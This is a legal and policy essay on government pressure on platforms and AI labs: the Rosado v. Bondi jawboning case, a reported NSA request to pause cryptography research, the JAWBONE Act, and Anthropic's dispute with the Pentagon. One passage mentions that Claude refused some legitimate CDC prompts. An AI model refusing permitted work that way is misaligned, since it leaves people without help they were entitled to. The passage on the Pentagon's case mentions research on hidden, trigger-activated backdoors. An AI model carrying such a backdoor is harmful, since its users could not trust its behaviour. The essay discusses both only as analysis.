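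## Official pressure on platforms and AI labs to restrict speech or research

A company can challenge a Section 702 directive in court, but officials can also get what they want without a legal order, by telephoning a company or criticising it in public. Using such informal pressure to make a private company do what the government could not lawfully order is called jawboning. The First Amendment lets officials ask a company to take down someone's speech but forbids them to threaten the company into doing it. In *Rosado v. Bondi* (2026), two plaintiffs won largely because officials had boasted about their demands. Someone whose chatbot starts refusing a question will rarely have such strong evidence that officials were responsible.

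### A Facebook group and an app about immigration agents

In January 2025, Kassandra Rosado set up a Facebook group, "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", where people posted videos and information about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. That August, Mark Hodges's company, Kreisau Group, released Eyes Up, a phone app for sharing videos of ICE operations. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) alleges that Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app in October because federal officials demanded it.

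Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist, had publicly flagged the Facebook group to Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. Bondi replied that her department had got Facebook to remove it, and Noem made almost the same claim in a post. Around 2 October, Apple removed Eyes Up and several similar apps. Bondi told Fox News that day that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", the best known of them. Apple told Kreisau Group that, according to information from law enforcement, Eyes Up broke its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Apple had known the app's purpose when it approved it in August.

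Rosado and Kreisau Group sued Bondi and Noem, but not the companies, in February 2026. On 17 April, Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that they would probably win and were entitled to a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. According to *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (Goldman, 2026), the judge held the officials responsible for the removals because both companies had previously reviewed and allowed the material, they reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials then publicly took credit.

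Alonso also found that the officials had demanded the removals and hinted at prosecution. In the post where she told platforms to be "PROACTIVE", for example, Noem promised to "prosecute those who dox our agents", meaning people who publish agents' private details. The judge accepted that this might not be a direct threat to prosecute Facebook or Apple, but held that a thinly veiled threat was enough.

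The two sides could not agree on the injunction's wording, so Judge Alonso took it from an earlier case about a sheriff and two credit card companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars the officials from any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook over the group or Apple over the app. It also required the government's lawyers to email the order to both companies, including each person officials had contacted about the removals. Otherwise, an employee who had given in to a private demand might not have known that it no longer applied.

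The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* shows no appeal up to late October. Judge Alonso refused to dismiss the case in August, and on 12 November the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, published by FIRE, the free speech group that represented the plaintiffs. Because the case settled, no appeals court has reviewed Alonso's reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

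The injunction could not restore the group or the app. Goldman, a law professor, points out that Facebook and Apple make the editorial choice whether to carry them, and that the government had already succeeded in keeping both offline for months.

### Telling persuasion from threats

In the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had set up an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The commission, created to protect young people from indecent books, had no power to ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, some of which were lawful, and four publishers sued.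 The distributor could in theory have ignored the notices, but the Court thought that people do not lightly disregard veiled threats of prosecution.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers and banks in New York, urged them in writing to consider the risks of doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and similar groups. The NRA alleged that she had also met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. She could enforce insurance law and criticise the NRA, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the group's advocacy.

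Courts commonly consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences for refusing. No single factor decides a case. Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar who was one of the NRA's lawyers, reviewed several lower-court decisions in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The outcomes depended heavily on the details of the letters involved.

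| Case | What the official did | Power over the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hammerhead v. Brezenoff* (1983) | Asked shops not to sell a board game mocking people on welfare | None; he ran the city's welfare agency | Lawful |
| *Penthouse v. Meese* (1991) | Sent companies testimony that they sold pornography and invited a reply before publishing a report | None; the commission was advisory | Lawful |
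| *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003) | Objected to an anti-gay billboard, mentioned the company's local profits and told it to call his lawyer | No direct power over billboards | A jury could find a threat |
| *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) | Told Visa and Mastercard to "cease and desist" from serving a website with sex adverts, alluding to money-laundering liability | He was a sheriff, though not their regulator | Probably unlawful |

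Volokh argues that a polite request can still alarm a company that depends on the government. He compares it to an employer's remarks about a union, which workers may hear as a warning because the employer can dismiss them. A disclaimer may not help much. In emails to social media companies, a federal cybersecurity agency promised not to act against them based on how they used its information, but Volokh thinks the companies would have been more worried about other parts of the government.

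### Tracing a removal to an official

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows that users can lose even with plenty of evidence of official pressure. Two states and five social media users sued dozens of Biden administration officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some of the officials' messages were blunt, and lower courts ordered the officials to stop. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The challengers to Section 702 in *Clapper* lost for the same reason.

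The majority required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a plaintiff's posts on that topic. The platforms had their own reasons to remove false claims about vaccines and had started doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them. To get an injunction, a plaintiff also had to show that this was likely to happen again. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito thought at least one plaintiff had shown enough. He warned that officials could now control speech if they did it subtly.

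Rosado and Kreisau Group met this standard because Facebook's and Apple's earlier reviews ruled out the usual explanation that the companies were just enforcing their own rules. Goldman asks what would have happened if Bondi and Noem had only thanked the companies for their help. The plaintiffs might then have known that the officials were pleased, but not that they had demanded anything.

### Why users rarely win against the company

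A user who cannot identify the responsible official might instead sue the company that removed the post, but these suits nearly always fail. A company that enforces its own policy is usually a private actor under *Blum*, even if it often does what officials ask, as Twitter did. Even if officials threatened the company, courts hesitate to hold it liable for a constitutional violation that the officials forced on it.

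The user's other claims are not much stronger. Section 230 blocks most claims over removed material, and terms of service usually let a company suspend an account. The company can also invoke its First Amendment right to choose what it publishes. Goldman lists many failed suits of this kind against Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

An AI lab's position is slightly different because its model writes the answers. Section 230 may not cover a model's own output, and courts have not settled whether that output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive them. Whatever courts decide on these questions, no law gives customers a general right to have a chatbot answer.

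### Three ways to ask an AI lab

Suppose a Homeland Security official contacts an AI lab about people who use its model to map sightings of immigration agents. She wants the lab to make the model refuse such prompts, to ban one user who publishes the maps, and to log every conversation on the subject.

If she explains that the maps could endanger officers and asks the lab to consider changing its policy, the refusals and the ban would probably be lawful. Volokh gives a similar example of officials asking a newspaper to delay a story because it could get an intelligence source killed. A user who sued would have to prove that the request carried an implied threat. The user may have another argument if officials spend months directing the lab's policy. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that such involvement could make a platform's decisions the government's even without a threat, but that ruling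 lost its authority when the Supreme Court reversed it in *Murthy*.

The request to log conversations is riskier for the government, because encouragement alone can make the Fourth Amendment apply, as in *Skinner*. If prosecutors later used the logs, the defendant would have to show that the official's request led the lab to examine or keep the conversations. The lab might say that it had planned to do so anyway for safety reasons.

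In the second version, the official adds that her department is reviewing which AI suppliers "take officer safety seriously". The lab sells to the government, so it could reasonably read this as a warning about its contracts. Under *Vullo*, a court would probably find it unconstitutional to pressure the lab over the model's answers and the banned user. The user would need evidence that the official sent the message, that she had influence over contracts, and that the lab acted because of the message. He would also have to show that his speech was lawful, which would be easy if he reported sightings in a public street but impossible if he shared a plan to ambush an agent. He could sue even if the government had not cancelled a contract. The official's message would also make it easier to show that the lab's logging was a government search.

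Third, the department could put its demands in a contract. If it buys a model for its own staff, it can generally specify which questions that version should refuse, because the government may choose what it pays for. It could also log its own employees' use, within limits. A clause requiring the lab to refuse the same questions from all its other customers would be much harder to defend. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could direct how the groups spent the grant but could not use it to control what they said elsewhere.

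The lab would be the natural plaintiff to challenge such a clause, though it might prefer to keep the contract. A user who sued would have to show that the clause caused the refusal, which should be easier than proving what someone said in a phone call, provided the contract is public or a court orders the lab to produce it. If the clause also required the lab to log every customer's conversations and hand over the results, the logging would resemble the compulsory testing in *Skinner*. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance uses concerns a related problem, retaliation against a lab for its own policy.

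### A changed refusal leaves little evidence

When Facebook deletes a group, its creator knows what disappeared and when. Apple told Kreisau Group which rule it had applied and that law enforcement had been in touch. But when a lab changes what its model refuses by retraining it, rewriting its hidden instructions or adjusting a classifier that screens prompts, users receive no notice. Someone who had never asked about a newly restricted topic may assume that the model always refused to discuss it.

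Even showing that a model has begun refusing more often can take work, because it may answer a question once and refuse it the next time. Suppose it refuses 20% of questions on a topic before an update and 35% afterwards. A researcher would have to test each version on about 135 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The lab may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone suspects official pressure.

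That test would reveal a change but not its cause. Labs often revise their models to prevent misuse, avoid lawsuits or fix earlier mistakes, and any of these could explain the new refusals. *Murthy* therefore makes it even harder to sue officials who press AI labs than those who pressed social media platforms. A banned user is in a stronger position because the lab made a decision about one account on a known date. Other users could get the evidence they need if labs recorded each policy change, the reason for it and any official who asked for it.

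### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials may have good reasons to use informal pressure, as a reported NSA request in late 2026 shows. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request came weeks before the story and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December.

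*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), reports that the labs approached the government first. At least three told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the labs had paused.

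On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Two days later, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was considering such limits.

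On the published facts, the request looks more like persuasion than coercion. Nobody has reported a threat, the labs had volunteered the information, and they had strong reasons not to publish a way to read the world's bank transfers. The First Amendment clearly protects publishing mathematics, but how far it protects running a model to look for new results is less clear. Even a binding order to pause might therefore not be entirely a free speech question.

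Two things could change that assessment. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, a large customer for AI, so a lab might worry about refusing its requests. The Axios article, as reproduced in a post by interstice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, also reports that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. VandeHei likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If the NSA can in practice stop a lab from releasing a model, its requests carry much more weight with labs than they would with a newspaper editor.

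The new safeguards also affect people outside the companies. A graduate student might ask a model to help test a proposed encryption method for weaknesses, and the model might refuse. The lab may have decided on that refusal on its own, or the NSA may have suggested it. The student could not find out which, and she would probably lose under *Murthy* because the lab had good reasons of its own to refuse.

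### Informal cooperation and its costs

The main advantage of an informal request is speed. A lab can restrict a finding the same afternoon, while a regulation takes months and a court order requires someone to identify a law that the research would break. An informal request can also be kept secret. If the government publicly ordered labs to stop studying one method of attack, it would reveal to foreign intelligence services which method looked promising. A public order would also be hard to defend, because courts are very reluctant to block publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

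The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint by cryptography researchers before. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might violate export law, which alarmed researchers. In 1981 a study group that included mathematicians and computer scientists recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Researchers knew about the arrangement and could debate it, and academic cryptography continued to grow.

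Secret requests make mistakes harder to correct. The NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unfixed. But companies and hospitals need to know when to replace vulnerable encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. Her argument is strongest against a long pause and less persuasive against a delay of a few weeks while engineers repair critical systems.

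Volokh thinks that when officials and platforms cooperate regularly to restrict speech, they should do it "with public scrutiny, rather than behind closed doors", even if the cooperation is constitutional. Disclosure would also reduce the problem in *Murthy*, because users who do not know about a request cannot prove that it caused a removal.

### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which covers both coercion and disclosure. As introduced, it would bar federal agencies and employees from coercing broadcasters, online services or AI providers into restricting lawful speech. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 16 September, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Like the surveillance reform bills, it will lapse in January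 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

The bill would let people harmed by coercion sue for damages as well as an injunction. That would be a substantial change, because the Supreme Court has made it very difficult to get damages from federal officials for violating the First Amendment. A longstanding statute lets people sue state officials, but those officials often have immunity. Vullo, for example, escaped the NRA's claim in 2025 when the Second Circuit held that the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The bill would also let a judge order 30 days of limited evidence-gathering, and possibly 30 more, before deciding whether to dismiss a case. Plaintiffs like those in *Murthy* could use that time to look for the evidence they lacked connecting an official's message to a removal.

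For AI systems, the bill covers pressure to change a model's answers or limit a user's access, such as an official threatening a lab into refusing a topic or banning an account. It does not list logging a topic, reporting users or pausing the lab's own research, so the right to sue would mostly not cover threats made for those purposes. The bill also exempts instructions about an agency's own use of a model.

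The JAWBONE Act would require agencies to record their contacts with companies about what people may say or see, including contacts about moderation policies. The records would go to a public portal run by the White House science office, according to PolicyRisk's *JAWBONE Act*. McKinney (2026), in *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure to Silence Lawful Online Speech*, describes this as a transparency system. In *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute asks Congress to pass the bill quickly.

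The bill defines coercion broadly enough to include implying that an "unfavorable action" is possible. A federal safety tester who tells a lab that its model gives dangerous biological advice may worry that any mention of regulation will lead to a lawsuit. Judges could consider whether the official was sharing useful facts or helping the lab follow existing law, which should protect most such conversations. But cautious officials might still say less than they should, especially if every message appeared on a public website.

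Properly classified information is exempt from the records, so the NSA could probably keep most of its cryptography request out of them. Congress could instead require agencies to log classified requests privately, send them promptly to an inspector general and the intelligence committees, and publish them after a fixed period unless a judge allowed a delay. The NSA could still warn a lab the same afternoon without revealing the weakness, and someone outside the agency would know what it had asked for and could check whether the reason still applied.

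## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance uses

Anthropic supplied the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, with its AI model, Claude, on terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans. The department threatened the company in person and set a deadline, but Anthropic refused to drop the terms. On 27 February 2026 the government banned Anthropic's products and moved to label the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how far the government could go. Both cases concern the company's rights, so neither will decide whether the government may monitor Americans in the way Anthropic feared.

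### From contract terms to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a largely undisputed history. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. Its usage policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without human control. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

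That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic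 supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, an online copy of the first court decision, gives examples of the orders' reach. The National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

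The formal paperwork, dated 3 March, contained two designations under different laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the company had to split its challenge because the newer law sends disputes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

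| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law is aimed at | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California, which also reviewed the announcements of 27 February | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction against the government | 8 April: refusal to suspend the designation |
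| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered the case before it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the injunction also stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the second designation. In September, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were distinct actions, so the California ruling did not help Anthropic there (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

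For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California ruling still blocks the wider measures, including the ban across all agencies and the boycott by contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

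### Why "all lawful uses" was the sticking point

A promise to obey the law does little to limit what an agency might do with data it already has, because the law forbids few uses of that data. Such data includes location records bought from a broker, for which no court has yet required a warrant.

If a Pentagon office bought a year of location data on ten million American phones and asked an AI model to profile each owner, including their home, workplace, doctors and regular companions, some rules would apply. For example, the Privacy Act restricts files on people's political activities, and the department's manuals require an authorised purpose for intelligence work on Americans. But the department interprets its manuals and can rewrite them. If its lawyers approved the project, a vendor that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have no contractual ground to object. Anthropic's term would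 forbid the project whether or not it was legal.

Amodei made this argument in his emails to Michael, writing that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was illegal. If both sides meant the same thing by "mass surveillance," the clause would not have restricted anything the Pentagon wanted to do, though the department could still object on principle to letting a supplier write rules for it. But the term has no settled legal definition, so an official could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal while regarding the profiling of ten million phone owners as ordinary analysis of commercial data.

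Anthropic's clause was a weak safeguard in practice. The court called it "a purely contractual limit", because the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy through the software. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or the press. The clause also did not protect people who were not American.

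Other labs accepted the Pentagon's wording, at least as a starting point. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. xAI reportedly agreed to the "all lawful" standard for classified work in February, but did not publish its contract. OpenAI announced an agreement hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, and published some of the terms, which allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and referred to existing surveillance law. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

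After public criticism, OpenAI published an amendment that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This covers the profiling example much better than only a promise to obey the law. It also shows that the Pentagon would accept some limit on its use of purchased data when it was not in a dispute with the AI supplier. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" weaken the amendment, because an agency can always say it collected Americans' data incidentally while looking for foreigners.

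### Punishment for speech or for refusing a contract

Anthropic's main constitutional claim is retaliation. It had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that it had shown all three.

Her best evidence came from the government's own documents. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. Michael listed several grievances, including Anthropic's usage terms and a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about a military operation. But he wrote that the risk had grown as the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". In their announcements, Trump called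 Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in place for about two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern, the private talks had stayed polite, and Hegseth first mentioned the label after the dispute reached the newspapers. She also inferred from a government filing that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the contract. That inference is less convincing, since Hegseth had offered the company that option on 24 February.

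The D.C. Circuit majority, by contrast, held that the motive for the designation was Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and "not its speech", according to the full title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing a ban on agencies with no military role and a boycott of a company's private customers. Neither makes much sense as a response to a failed contract, and punishment is the most natural explanation. The Washington court was mainly reviewing the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a department might well want after talks had failed, regardless of what Anthropic had told reporters. But the same week of public insults preceded both designations, which is a problem for the government.

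The government also argued that it was acting as a customer, and customers may choose their suppliers. Anthropic agrees with the general point, and begins its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) by saying that the case is not about forcing the department to do business with it. But even a government customer may not punish a supplier's speech as it likes. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county stopped using a rubbish haulier who had criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors, although judges must weigh their speech against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin thought this test, which is more lenient towards the government, did not apply, because a buyer does not tell other companies whom they may trade with. She added that Anthropic would win under it anyway.

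Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, raises a more basic objection, that refusing to sell something is conduct, not speech. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) supports him. In that case, law schools wanted to keep military recruiters out to protest the ban on openly gay soldiers. The Supreme Court held that excluding recruiters was conduct, since nobody would understand the message unless the schools explained it, and the schools were still free to criticise the policy.

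Dorf's objection is a good answer to any claim that the refusal itself is protected, but it does not defeat Anthropic's case, which also rests on Amodei's essay, interview and public statement. Lin relied on *NRA v. Vullo*, a case about insurers and the gun lobby, to show that officials can suppress speech by attacking the speaker's business relationships. As a result, a lab that refuses surveillance work and publicly explains why has a strong First Amendment claim if officials punish it, while one that refuses quietly may have to rely on procurement law.

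### What the supply chain laws allow

Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorised it. It argued only that the order had no legal effect, though Hegseth had said it was final and took effect immediately. Anthropic lost a broader claim that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products.

The main question about the California designation was what counts as a supply chain risk. Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage. Congress passed it because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code, and a company that states its terms openly is not acting covertly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no discussion of any. Regulations required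 a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but the department used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

The government changed its technical argument for the designation during the litigation. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter it in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" future versions. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

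Her confidence in testing may be too high. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be given a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and that standard safety training may fail to remove it. A buyer who cannot rule this out has to trust the seller to some extent. But this is true of every AI supplier, so it cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

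In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's lack of trust in Anthropic as sufficient grounds for the supply-risk label. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Section 4713 makes that conclusion easier to reach because it covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", and she dissented in September over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing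 En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

That criticism is persuasive because, if "manipulate" covers any design choice the buyer dislikes, a supplier that openly builds a model to refuse certain tasks becomes a security risk under a law aimed at saboteurs. The majority's reading would make more sense if Anthropic had threatened to change Claude without telling the Pentagon, but Lin found no evidence that it had tried or planned to interfere with military operations.

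The courts differed largely in how much they deferred to the executive on national security. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference but found its behaviour hard to reconcile with real fear. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national defence days before calling it a threat. In April, news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

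Anthropic also had a due process argument. The government must usually give notice and a chance to respond before it publicly brands someone and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Anthropic saw the reasons for its designation only after it had sued. Lin thought the lack of notice mattered in practice because the company could have quickly corrected the mistake about remote access. She relied on an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit had required notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A month later, a panel of the same court held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under either the 2018 law or the Constitution. The full court may want to address why Anthropic, an American supplier, should get less notice than Hesai.

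### Whether training a model is expression

A more ambitious argument would protect the lab's choices about the model itself. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create websites for same-sex weddings, because the websites would be her own speech. By analogy, a lab that trains a model to refuse certain requests expresses its values, and the government may not make it train a model that expresses different ones. Anthropic could cite the long document it publishes on the character and values it wants Claude to have.

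The argument fits only some of what the Pentagon threatened. Deleting a contract clause does not change the model, so it compels no new expression. Declining to buy Claude compels nothing either. An order under the Defense Production Act to retrain Claude to build profiles of Americans would be much closer to *303 Creative*, but Hegseth never issued one. Anthropic did not list *303 Creative* among its authorities in the D.C. Circuit. It relied on decisions about retaliation and expressive conduct, including one about flag burning. Lin decided Anthropic's case on retaliation and did not address its other free speech theories.

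The analogy has problems even when applied to an order to retrain. Colorado had agreed that the designer's websites were expressive, and no government is likely to concede that about a model. Training shapes the text a model produces, but it also creates a tool that sorts records and writes software, and courts give less protection to code that only makes a machine work. Much of a model's output also depends on the user's request, unlike a wedding website, whose designer chose its message.

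The theory could also undermine AI safety rules. If training is a lab's protected speech, a law requiring models to refuse help with biological weapons would compel speech. The government might still defend that law in court as narrowly drawn to prevent mass deaths, but less urgent safety requirements could fail. A court could avoid this by protecting a lab against orders to adopt a political viewpoint while treating safety requirements as ordinary product regulation. That distinction would be hard to apply in a dispute over surveillance, because Anthropic said its limit reflected both values and reliability.

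### A company's refusal as a safeguard

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, thinks officials who answer to voters should set these limits. Its lawyer Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

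This argument has considerable merit. Nobody elected Amodei, and another supplier might use the same freedom to forbid investigations of its investors. Restrictions can also block work that almost everyone supports. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Commanders also could not make reliable plans if the Pentagon had to call Anthropic for permission whenever it needed an exception, as Michael said the company proposed at a meeting in December 2025.

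"Veto" overstates the power Anthropic had, though, because the Pentagon could buy from other companies and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The word would fit better if only one company could supply a capable enough model, or if the supplier could switch the model off during an operation. Elected government also includes Congress, which has not voted to let the Pentagon profile Americans in bulk. An "all lawful uses" clause leaves that decision to department lawyers, whose opinions the public may never see. In her March ruling, Lin declined to choose between the two sides on this, calling it a public policy question that was not for the court to answer.

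If Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, it will be able to refuse surveillance work without the government driving away its other customers. This protection matters because a lab will not refuse if it expects refusal to ruin it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and over a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. A smaller company might have given in before a judge heard the case.

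The people in the location data would gain no rights of their own. They are not parties to the contract and would have great difficulty enforcing it, even if they found out that the Pentagon had broken it. They also could not stop Anthropic from dropping the surveillance clause. Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the Pentagon several times, and it could do so again under a new chief executive or after a bad financial year. If Anthropic kept the clause, the Pentagon could run the same analysis on another company's model.

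Congress could turn the clause into law by requiring agencies to get a judge's approval before using AI to profile Americans in bulk, including from data they had bought. The law would apply no matter which model an agency used, and it could let people sue when officials broke it. It could also include exceptions for emergencies, which would address the Pentagon's fair complaint about having to call a supplier for permission.
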